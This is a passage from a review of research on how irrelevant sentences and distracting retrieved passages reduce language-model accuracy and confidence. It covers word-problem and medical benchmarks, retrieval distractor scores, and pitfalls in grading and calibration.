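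Text matching also marks some correct answers wrong. Sánchez audited such a grader and found that it rejected "$8.4M" when the reference answer was "$8.4 million". Accepting a few such equivalents changed 46 grades across 10 of the 41 questions. Under a broader provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 80 fell from 72 to about 50 percent. This drop makes sense because a model is often justifiably confident in a correct answer, and when the grader rejects that answer, it is counted as confidently wrong.

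Many researchers use a second language model as the judge. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) checked 100 outputs by hand and found one case in which its judge disagreed with a person. This check is useful because even a fairly good judge distorts a comparison. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. In the 100-question example, measured accuracy would be 86.5 percent without the irrelevant context and 69.5 percent with it, a drop of 17 points instead of 20. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating these two rates on answers that people have also graded, using them to correct the measured accuracy, and adding a confidence interval.

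The correction can fail if the judge's error rates vary. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same estimated error rates for two models can make the worse one look better. A comparison of clean and distracted answers probably has the same weakness. Distractors tend to produce plausible errors, and if the judge accepts 20 percent of those errors instead of 10 percent, the measured drop in the example shrinks to 14 points. People should therefore check a sample of answers from both conditions.

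*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes two common ways to mark a question correct or wrong when a study samples 20 answers to measure uncertainty. The first grades a separate answer, generated by taking the most likely token at each step. The second grades all 20 samples and uses the majority grade. If the separate answer is correct but 11 of the 20 samples are wrong, the question counts as correct under the first method and wrong under the second.

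### The confidence prompt

Results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave a Llama model English questions, first with no passages and then with ten passages that didn't contain the answer. When one prompt asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage, adding the passages improved the Brier score from 0.445 to 0.139. When confidence was measured by agreement among sampled answers, adding them worsened the score from 0.127 to 0.192. Both calculations left out refusals.

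ECE alone can miss the effect of a prompt. Liu and colleagues compared three prompts for Llama-3.1-8B on passages from one search system. Average ECE was about 0.53 with both a plain prompt and one that asked for confidence at each step. But average AUROC was 0.60 with the plain prompt and 0.42 with the other, so confidence went from tending to be slightly higher on correct answers to tending to be slightly higher on wrong ones. The prompts may also have changed the answers. Either way, a paired test must use the same prompt wording in both conditions, and one prompt isn't enough to support a general claim about a model.

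### Distractors that change the correct answer

A changed answer is an error only if the correct answer is still the same after the distractor is added. Jawad and Caragea test whether a model can tell that one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence calls a singer the Queen of Rockabilly, and the second, which follows from it, calls her the Queen or the First Lady of Rockabilly. Their distractor adds "This sentence contradicts the premise" to the second sentence. Read literally, the longer text no longer follows from the first sentence, because it now includes the false claim that it contradicts that sentence. A model that changes its answer may therefore have read the text correctly.

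Instructions can have the same effect. The prompt that Zhou, Medina and Chawla use to simulate retrieval requires the model to answer strictly from the sources provided. If the only source is false, a model that repeats it is following instructions. The answer is still wrong and would still mislead a user, but the flip rate then measures instruction-following as well as distraction.

The best safeguard is to have people answer both versions of each question, or at least of a sample of them, before any model does. Checks of this kind can change a study's main result. Sánchez found that two of the 41 questions conflicted with their source documents. Removing them reduced the number of models that showed a clear drop in accuracy with the full folder from four of the six to two.

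### What a study should report

A study that claims distractors make a model confidently wrong should report at least five things:

- the flip rate
- the confidence on flipped answers, before and after, including the share above a stated threshold
- AUROC with the distractors present
- the refusal rate in both conditions
- the same model's results on the clean questions

ECE and the Brier score are useful additions to these measures but can't replace any of them. The figures also need error bars that treat the question as the unit, because ten distractors added to one question share a single clean answer and so are not ten independent tests. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, each with all of its variants.

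No known study reports all five. These four come closest:

| Study | Flip rate | Confidence on flipped answers | AUROC with distractors | Refusal rate | Clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Medina and Chawla | Only charts of accuracy per question | Charts of uncertainty | No | No | No passages |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Only the mean over all answers | Yes | No | Gold passage alone |
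| Zhou, Huang and colleagues | Only accuracy, by what the model already knew | No | No, mainly Brier scores | Yes | No passages |
| Sánchez | Only the drop in accuracy | Chart of all wrong answers, flipped or not | No | Not scored | Needed documents alone |

Zhou, Medina and Chawla have the best design for this purpose because they track individual questions whose answers change from correct to wrong and examine uncertainty on those questions. But their charts average only the least uncertain tokens in each answer, so a reader can't work out how many of the newly wrong answers had a confidence above 80 percent. Their AUROC figures come from separate tests without added passages.

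In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked developers' technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, with or without distractors.

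## Irrelevant sentences added to a problem

The problem about Maria's soap comes from GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), a test that Shi and colleagues built from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 school word problems. They picked 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, so that wrong answers to the altered versions would mostly be due to the added text. Sixty of the problems take two steps to solve, and the longest take seven.

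They then inserted one sentence just before each question, using templates such as "The shoe size of [ROLE] is [NUMBER]". The sentences varied in three ways. Half the templates were on the problem's topic and half were not. The person was either connected to someone in the problem, such as Maria's neighbour, or a stranger called Ada or Tom. The inserted number was either within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range. Combining these options gave 58,052 variants, about 580 for each base problem.

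Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the added sentences left the answers unchanged, and they reworded some questions. For example, one problem asks how many cherry saplings "she" has left, meaning Kim. An added sentence about potatoes that Kim's mother plants made "she" ambiguous, so they replaced it with "Kim".

To limit the cost, they ran the models on a random sample of 4,000 variants, about 40 per base problem, and reported two scores. Micro accuracy is the share of variants a model answers correctly. Macro accuracy is the share of base problems for which it answers every variant correctly. The table gives both scores in percent for two OpenAI models.

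| Model and prompt | Clean problems | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6 |
| code-davinci-002, subproblems first | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18 |
| code-davinci-002, Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5 |
| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 80.0 | 68.4 | 9 |
| text-davinci-003, subproblems first | 81.0 | 76.3 | 5 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 lost almost 23 points and solved only 6 of the 100 base problems under every variant in the sample. Macro accuracy is strict, because one error in about 40 attempts fails the whole problem. A model that got 99 percent of variants right, with its errors scattered at random, would score only 67 percent. But if code-davinci-002's errors had been random, it would have had almost no chance of solving even one problem under all 40 variants, so they must cluster in certain problems.

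Shi and colleagues also divide micro accuracy by the clean score, which gives 76 percent for this model and prompt. If the added sentence never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the flip rate was about 24 percent. Random variation between runs can't explain those flips, because the model always took the most likely next token and so would have answered the clean problem the same way each time.

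### Which sentences do the most damage

The topic of the sentence mattered more than the name or the number. These are the micro accuracies of code-davinci-002, in percent, for each version of the three features.

| Added sentence | Chain of thought | Subproblems first | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic / off topic | 63.1 / 80.7 | 70.8 / 83.4 | 44.1 / 63.5 |
| Connected person / stranger | 68.3 / 76.6 | 77.0 / 78.2 | 50.7 / 58.4 |
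| Number of similar size / very different | 70.2 / 74.6 | 77.2 / 77.8 | 54.3 / 54.5 |

The pattern was weaker for text-davinci-003. With chain of thought, its accuracy was 63.3 percent when the added sentence was on topic and 72.9 percent when it was off topic, but mentioning a connected person made no difference. When the model split problems into subproblems, even the topic changed its accuracy by less than 2 points.

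Off-topic sentences also lowered accuracy. With chain of thought, code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0 percent on the clean problems to 80.7 percent when the added sentence was about something like a shoe size. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) likewise reports that random sentences lowered Llama-2-70B-chat's accuracy and that sentences on the problem's topic lowered it more.

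### Two kinds of error

In the simplest errors, the model uses the irrelevant number in its calculation. In one problem, Lucy has 65 dollars in the bank, deposits 15 and withdraws 4, which leaves 76. When Shi and colleagues added that Lucy's mother pays 10 dollars a month in rent, all three prompting methods produced solutions that subtracted the 10 and gave 66. Comparing the three answers would not have exposed the error, because they were the same.

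In other cases the model doesn't use the irrelevant number but gets the steps wrong, as when it left out the fact that Maria's soap lasts two months. Another problem states that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years ago. With chain of thought, the model skipped the two years, subtracted the six instead of adding them, and answered 14. The Python program correctly calculated that Claire is 18 but also subtracted the six, and printed 12. It calculated the father's age too but never used it.

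Someone who checks for distraction by looking for the irrelevant number in the final sum would catch the error about Lucy but miss the ones about Maria and Jessica.

### Clauses that look relevant

A person can usually see that the sentences added in GSM-IC don't matter. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote clauses that are harder to dismiss. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. For a version called GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation"), they added a clause that seems to affect the calculation but doesn't.

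In a well-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Without the clause (%) | With the clause (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
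| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

The full results list identical GSM-NoOp scores for the base and chat versions of some open models, including Llama 3 8B, so the figures for open models call for some caution. The paper's other main finding is that models do worse when only the names and numbers change, but *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated that test on 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. It did not examine the added clauses, where the drops are much larger. Even if the 100 templates count as only 100 independent questions, o1-preview's 15-point drop is about three standard errors.

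A more serious objection is that some of the added clauses can reasonably be read as relevant. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker mentions something for a reason, and words like "but" and "assuming" strengthen that impression. One GSM-NoOp question gives the prices of ten sourdough loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Mirzadeh and colleagues count 60 dollars as correct, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered 39. That reading is fair, because the "if" clause has no purpose if the answer is 60.

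The models' wrong answers to the other printed examples are harder to defend. In the kiwi question, the size of the kiwis doesn't affect how many there are. Another question asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, and adds that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The answer is 291 dollars, but o1-preview took 10 percent off and answered 261.90, which is last year's price. Ambiguity also can't easily explain the sharp drop in the weaker models' accuracy, since o1-preview got 77 percent of such questions right and Gemma 2 27B only 30 percent.

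Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If the errors came from an assumption that everything in a problem matters, the examples should have corrected it. The results are evidence against that explanation, though only from two small models.

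### Separating the number from the suggestion

An added clause makes the problem longer, introduces a number and suggests an operation. Qu and Gomes (2026) tested these effects separately in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Because the original GSM-NoOp questions are not public, they had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three new clauses for each template, and a person chose one. They then wrote neutral clauses of the same length, some with the same number as the distracting clause and some with no number. The table gives accuracy in percent with chain-of-thought prompting.

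| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| Neutral, no number | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Neutral, same number | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Distracting | 78.0 | 55.6 |
| Relevant, requires one more step | 91.2 | 76.1 |

Extra length barely lowered scores, and adding a number with no use in the problem lowered Llama's score by about 5 points. The distracting clause lowered it by 17 points, mostly because the clause suggested a way to use the number. A clause that did require another calculation lowered Llama's score by less than 4 points, so the distracting clause lowered it over four times as much as making the problem harder did.

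These results don't settle the objection about ambiguity. If a clause misleads because a reasonable reader would think it matters, it should still cause more errors than a neutral clause containing the same number. Qu and Gomes checked a sample of the questions by hand, but answers from people who didn't know the purpose of the test would be better evidence.

Qu and Gomes also looked for where the calculation goes wrong inside Llama, which passes a text through 80 layers that each revise its internal representation of the text. They used questions that the model got right with the neutral clause and wrong with the distracting one. In each test, they replaced the representation of the distracting version with that of the neutral version at a single layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured the probability of the final answer. The replacement had its full effect up to layer 22 and almost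 none by layer 36, so the model had already extracted the information it used from the question by layer 36.

Other experiments in the paper link those layers to choosing which operations to perform, while the specific numbers enter at about layer 40. On this account, the distracting clause leads the model to choose the wrong operations rather than to miscalculate. This fits both kinds of error in GSM-IC, where the solution for Lucy's balance includes an extra subtraction and the one for Maria's soap omits a division.

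Attention heads are model components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In those layers, Qu and Gomes also identified 134 heads whose output worked against using the clause. Doubling that output corrected 51 percent of the wrong answers. Doubling the output of a similar number of random heads from other layers corrected 19 percent, which suggests that almost any disturbance could have reversed a fair share of the errors.

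### Programs that write distractors

Another weakness of handwritten templates is that a model can learn to recognize them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, argue that the distractors in GSM-IC are easy to spot because they introduce new characters, such as Claire's father. An older dataset adds a pet shop's humidity to a question about how many cats the shop has left.

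Their own method, IGC-MWP, has GPT-3.5-turbo add a condition to a problem and then check that the condition involves a quantity, makes the problem harder, fits the story and isn't explicitly described as irrelevant. If the condition fails a check, the model tries again with an explanation of what was wrong. In one resulting problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and the added condition is that a medium pizza has 12.

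Llama 2 7B scored 62.0 percent on the original problems, 56.3 percent on the set with the humidity example and 40.2 percent on the new one. Part of that drop may come from faulty questions. One rejected draft had a girl's grandparents give her another 2 dollars, which changed the amount she still needed from 5 dollars to 3. A language model caught this mistake, but the method uses only language models to check the questions, and if they miss a similar mistake, a correct answer will be marked wrong.

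### More distractors and longer solutions

Adding one sentence is a mild test compared with a real document. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, a benchmark that controls both the number of distractors and the length of the solution. A program builds a network of quantities, some calculated from others, and marks the path that leads to the answer. It then adds quantities to the network that are not on the path and turns everything into sentences, such as how many supermarkets of each kind a campus has. A checker can compare each step of a model's solution with the marked path.

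The test covered six models, solutions of two to five steps, and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. Under its strictest score, step accuracy, a solution counts as correct only if every equation is correct. On five-step problems, xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with 15, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26 to 2 percent. Distractors did less harm when the solution was shorter.

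The reported error rates are a better guide than the formula Yang, Huang and colleagues use to summarize them. In the formula, the error rate grows roughly as m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ is about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between 1 and 15 distractors, but the reported rate rose only from 57 to 81 percent, or 1.4 times.

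The tests start at one distractor, so they don't measure the effect of adding the first. Each further distractor also makes the text longer, so the tests don't separate the effect of distraction from the effect of length. Qu and Gomes found that length alone did little harm, but they added only one clause rather than fifteen.

Final-answer accuracy fell less than step accuracy. Yang, Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed answer format, which the models learned from five examples in the prompt. Another likely reason is that GSM-DC uses arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5. Every answer is therefore a number from 0 to 4, and a blind guess is right about a fifth of the time. Some models may have reached the right number through faulty steps, which a user who reads only the final answer would not notice.

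### Parrots, jokes and medical exams

The effect also occurs with medical questions. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) took questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam and had GPT-4o write a sentence for each one. The sentence used a medical term from one of the wrong options, either in a joke or figure of speech, or in a remark about someone other than the patient.

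One question describes a boy with cloudy, red urine and asks what kind of virus is responsible. In the added sentence, the patient jokes that a mystery novel has a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o chose the option with single-stranded DNA. Its explanation called the joke "a direct clue" while also noting that the virus it had picked doesn't usually cause urinary infections. In another case, the model diagnosed a man who smelled of alcohol with low blood sugar because his aunt's friend carries candy for her own low blood sugar.

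GPT-4o repeatedly called the joke a "hint". Assuming that a detail is relevant is sensible when reading most exam questions, which seldom include one for no reason, but dangerous when reading notes from a real conversation with a patient, which are full of irrelevant details.

Accuracy fell by 1 to 18 points, depending on the model and the type of sentence. With the jokes, closed commercial models lost 3.8 points on average and general open models lost 10.9. Models with extra medical training lost 10.0, so the extra training gave little protection. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most robust.

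Those distractors each pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) searched for the most misleading distractors. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, write eight sentences for every wrong option, and kept the sentence that most strongly moved that model toward a wrong answer. Two doctoral students at a medical school reviewed 100 of the resulting questions and agreed that none of the added sentences changed the correct answer.

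All nine open models in the test lost between 19 and 30 points on the new distractors, compared with 7 to 13 on the earlier ones. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.7 percent on the clean questions to 40.7 percent. When a sentence was written to suggest a particular option, the models chose that option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they did without the sentence, so the errors were not random.

One sentence added to a question about a patient said that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama-3.1-8B then changed its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells, both of which are abnormal blood cells. When it wrote out its reasoning, it called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue. A model can correctly identify a detail as irrelevant in its explanation even when that detail determines its answer.

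To check that the added sentences were responsible for the lower accuracy, Hong and colleagues blocked the models' attention to them from later parts of the text. Average accuracy across four models rose from 40.8 to 64.4 percent, close to their accuracy without the added sentences. An added sentence could also help. When it pointed to the correct option, accuracy was 78.5 percent, and blocking it lowered accuracy to 65.0 percent. A model that relies on such hints is sometimes right for a bad reason, and its accuracy then overstates how well it understood the case.

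They also tried switching off a fixed set of attention heads that earlier research had linked to distraction. This raised accuracy to 58.8 percent when the sentence pointed to a wrong option but cut it to 32.9 percent when the sentence pointed to the correct one. The models were avoiding whichever option the sentence pointed to, rather than ignoring the sentence. The head-doubling experiment on word problems needs a similar check, using problems where the extra clause matters.

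### Newer models, and how sure they were

None of these results comes from a leading 2026 model, so they don't show how much of the effect remains in the best current models. The newest commercial models tested, such as o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from the first half of 2025, and the two 2026 experiments with added sentences used open models from 2024 and 2025.

There is reason to expect that irrelevant sentences reduce accuracy less in more capable models. On GSM-NoOp, o1-preview lost half as many points as GPT-4o, and in the medical test by Vishwanath and colleagues, models that did better on the clean questions generally lost less. The closest evidence from 2026 is Sánchez's test with financial documents, in which some leading models still lost accuracy, but the distractors there were whole files rather than single sentences.

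The results also don't show how confident the models were, because all of these studies scored answers as right or wrong. Two of them used probabilities, but Qu and Gomes measured the probability of the final answer only to find where in the model the plan went wrong.

For each candidate distractor, Hong and colleagues took GPT-OSS-120B's log-probability for a wrong option and subtracted its log-probability for the correct one, then kept the sentence with the largest difference. This favours sentences that make the model prefer a wrong answer by a wide margin, which are the ones most likely to make it confidently wrong. The drop in accuracy shows that these sentences also misled the nine other models, but it doesn't show how strongly those models preferred the wrong option.

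## Retrieved passages that do not answer the question

Hong and colleagues had to search for the most misleading sentence to add to a question. A retrieval system can find misleading text by accident, because it looks for passages that resemble the question, and a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it.

Researchers found this weakness well before chatbots. In SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, a model receives a question and a Wikipedia paragraph and has to pick out the words that answer the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. In one example, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. A model answered correctly until they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".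 It then answered Jeff Dean, although the added sentence had a different number and a different event from the question.

They made these sentences in four steps:

1. Change the meaning of the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same grammatical type, in this case "Central Park".
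3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that conflicts with the correct answer.

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. Adding one approved sentence, chosen at random, lowered the average over sixteen models from 75 to about 47, but lowered people's scores only from 93 to 89. When they tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the worst result, the models' average fell to 36.

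Those models were much simpler than today's and could only copy words from the paragraph. Jia and Liang concluded that the models couldn't distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that merely shares its words. Retrieval makes that mistake more likely, since search engines select passages that are similar to the question in wording and meaning.

### Random and related passages

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, tested whether the topic of an unhelpful passage matters. They took 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model the gold passage, which contains the answer, along with other passages. These were either related distractors, which were the retrieval system's top results that lacked the answer, or random Wikipedia passages. These are the accuracies of Llama 2 7B, in percent, with the gold passage next to the question.

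| Passages added | Related | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Adding one related passage lowered the model's accuracy by almost 14 points, and adding another 17 lowered it by only 5 more. Random passages did less harm, and 14 of them left the model slightly more accurate than with the gold passage alone. In a more realistic test, the model received four search results, which might not contain the answer. Adding 15 random passages raised its accuracy from 18.7 to 25.3 percent. This increase is the source of the paper's much-repeated claim that noise can improve accuracy by 35 percent. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also improved accuracy.

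Gibberish probably doesn't help a model read, and an example from Cuconasu and colleagues suggests a more ordinary explanation for the improvement. The question asks who owned the *Millennium Falcon*, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. Given only the gold passage, which says that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian, the model answered "Han Solo". It gave the right answer only after the researchers added passages about a novelist and the version history of Android. The model was therefore already failing at an easy question before they added any distractors.

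Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the original results and then examined the models' responses. The original prompt limited answers to five tokens, allowed NO-RES as a response, and did not use the chat format that the models had learned in training. The software also cut off every response after 15 tokens. As a result, many of the wrong answers were unfinished sentences or needless refusals, especially when the prompt contained only the gold passage. The newer Llama 3 scored 68.7 percent with 12 random passages added but 14.6 percent with the gold passage alone, because most of its responses to the gold passage alone were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores.

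Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the five-token limit and the NO-RES option. Llama 3 now scored 87.0 percent with the gold passage alone and 85.1 percent with 14 random passages added. Across five models, 14 random passages lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Results varied more with a second wording of the prompt. Llama 2 lost 5 points and Qwen 2.5 gained 2, but random passages did not generally improve accuracy.

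The replication therefore undermines the paper's most surprising claim but supports the less surprising one, that random passages do little harm. The size of the harm from related passages remains somewhat uncertain, because Mazuryk and colleagues repeated that experiment only with the original prompt. Better prompting raised Llama 2's score with the gold passage alone by about 20 points, so the original prompt's faulty format may also have exaggerated the 14-point loss.

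### A score for how distracting a passage is

Dividing passages into random and related leaves out a lot, because some related passages mislead almost every model and others mislead none. Amiraz and colleagues give each passage a number, the distracting effect (DE), which they calculate for one question, one passage and one model:

1. Take a passage that doesn't contain the answer. They discard any passage that includes the correct answer as text, or from which a separate checking model can infer it.
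2. Put the question and the passage in a prompt that tells the model to answer from the documents, to reply NO-RESPONSE if they don't contain the answer, and not to use its own knowledge.
3. Run the model once and read the probability it gives to the first token of NO-RESPONSE at the point where its answer begins.
4. Subtract that probability from 1.

For question q and passage p, the formula is:

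DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Since the passage never contains the answer, NO-RESPONSE is always the correct reply. The score is the probability that the model writes something else. At 0.02, the model confidently rejects the passage, while at 0.98 it has in effect accepted the passage as containing an answer. At 0.5, it is equally likely to decline or to write something else.

Amiraz and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. These two groups cover 72 percent of the passages for Llama-3.1-8B and about 90 percent for the Qwen models. Few passages score near 0.5, which means the models were seldom uncertain about whether a passage answered the question, even when they were wrong.

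The score therefore measures the model's confidence in answering at all, which is a mistake here, but doesn't show which answer it would give. A score of 0.99 could come from one wrong date with a probability of 0.95 or from twenty dates with about 0.05 each, and only the first would be a confidently wrong answer in the sense used here.

The score can also count good behaviour as distraction. A model that disregards the instruction and gives the correct answer from memory scores close to 1, and so does one that declines in different wording, such as "The documents do not mention this". Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score only to rank passages for the same question, where such habits should affect every passage about equally. This is a fair defence of the rankings, but it doesn't cover the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, which are the same for every question.

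One of the seven models that Amiraz and colleagues tested, Falcon-3-3B, gave very high scores to most passages. They found that it often failed to follow the instruction to decline to answer.

The method's main advantage is that the model only has to read the prompt once, without writing anything, whereas comparing answers with and without a passage takes two full responses and someone to grade them. But the method needs token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on many of the leading closed models.

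### Hard and weak distractors beside a gold passage

A passage that scores high on its own doesn't necessarily do harm when the correct evidence is also in the prompt. Amiraz and colleagues tested this by pairing each gold passage with either a weak or a hard distractor. They tested each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Gold only | With a hard distractor | With a weak distractor |
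|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 71.5 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 73.9 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 75.2 | 80.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 73.7 | 80.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B lost half a point with a weak distractor and almost 7 points with a hard one. The score therefore predicts harm in a situation it doesn't measure. The largest model lost nearly as much as the 8-billion-parameter model, so greater size helped only modestly.

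Accuracy drops more when the relevant passage is missing. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B received five passages with each TriviaQA question. It answered 80.4 percent correctly with one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and 42.7 percent with five highly distracting ones. Some of that drop comes from losing the evidence, and without a score for the questions alone, there is no way to tell how many errors the distracting passages caused.

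Amiraz and colleagues also compared the scores that different models gave to the same passages. The rank correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, where 1 means that two models ranked the passages identically. The researchers conclude that the distracting effect is a property of the passage and depends little on the model. The correlations are high enough to show that the models share weaknesses, but a correlation of 0.47 still allows considerable disagreement. Two models can also rank the passages in the same order even if one is much easier to mislead.

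### The song in the wrong film

The passage that led Falcon-3-3B to name *Smokey and the Bandit II* as the film with Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" shows both the models' shared weakness and their disagreement. Read carefully, the passage only rules out that film. The correct response to it alone is NO-RESPONSE, yet its distracting effect was 1.00 for two of the 3-billion-parameter models and 0.97 for the third. The effect was 0.44 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.38 for Falcon-3-7B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, which evidently took account of the denial.

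The wording of the two passages probably made the error easier. The question was which movie "has" the song. According to the gold passage, the producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* approached Nelson about writing a song for the soundtrack, so a reader must infer that the song ended up in the film. The distractor has the song's title, the words "first appeared in" and the name of a film in one sentence. A model that matches the question to the most similar phrase will find a better match in the distractor, and will make the mistake unless it also takes into account the denial that goes with that phrase. Jia and Liang's sentence about Jeff Dean worked in much the same way.

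For comparison, Amiraz and colleagues replaced the distractor with a passage about other Nelson songs in other films, and Falcon-3-3B then answered *Honeysuckle Rose*. They call this passage a weak distractor, although its score for that model was 0.34, above their cut-off.

Some passages are harder for a model to handle than a denial. The passage about the later English version of *One Piece*, which gives a true date for a different broadcast, scored 1.00 on all seven models, including the one with 70 billion parameters. In a third example, the question asks when a car first had an airbag, and the expected answer is the 1970s. A passage says that in 1987 the Porsche 944 Turbo became the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard equipment. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 1987, even with the gold passage in the prompt. The Porsche passage also describes a first car with airbags, but adds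 the condition that both airbags were standard equipment.

### Why better retrievers can supply worse distractors

Both of those true but misleading passages came from a search, not from a model told to write a distractor, and this is typical. When Amiraz and colleagues compared retrieved and model-written passages, the top unhelpful result from a search with a reranker was the most distracting, or tied for most distracting, on 52 percent of questions. For model-written passages on a related topic, the figure was only 12 percent.

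They also found that an unhelpful passage near the top of the results was more distracting, on average, than one further down. Adding a reranker raised the average effect for the top five places, even though rerankers are meant to push unhelpful passages down.

A weak search engine returns a lot of unhelpful text that a model can easily ignore, such as pages that share a common word with the question. A better search engine filters these out, and the unhelpful passages that remain are harder to ignore because they have the right person or object, the right kind of event and often an answer of the right type. A reranker and the model that writes the answer have to make similar judgements about whether a passage fits the question, so a passage that the reranker mistakenly scores highly is likely to mislead the model too.

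In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave three models one passage containing the answer and a varying number of unhelpful ones. The unhelpful passages came from a strong retriever called e5, a weaker one called Contriever, the older keyword method BM25, or random sampling. The stronger the retriever, the more its unhelpful passages lowered accuracy. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro coped well with random passages but not with retrieved ones. A model can therefore pass a test that hides a fact in a long stretch of unrelated text and still do badly with real search results.

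Training a retriever to tell such passages apart didn't solve the problem either. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues tested ADORE, a retriever whose training concentrated on unhelpful look-alikes. One distractor from ADORE reduced Llama 2's accuracy to 40.7 percent, compared with 42.8 percent when the distractor came from their usual retriever.

None of this is a reason to use a worse search engine. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, compared four systems by giving their top five passages, in random order, to Qwen-2.5-7B. Stronger systems supplied more distracting passages, even when the calculation counted every relevant passage as zero. They also produced more correct answers:

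| Search system | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.0 |
| BM25 with reranker | 59.8 |
| BGE, a modern retriever | 68.4 |
| BGE with reranker | 71.0 |

A better search helped much more by finding the evidence more often than it hurt by returning harder distractors. Those distractors still do harm on questions where the search misses the answer or returns it alongside a convincing distractor.

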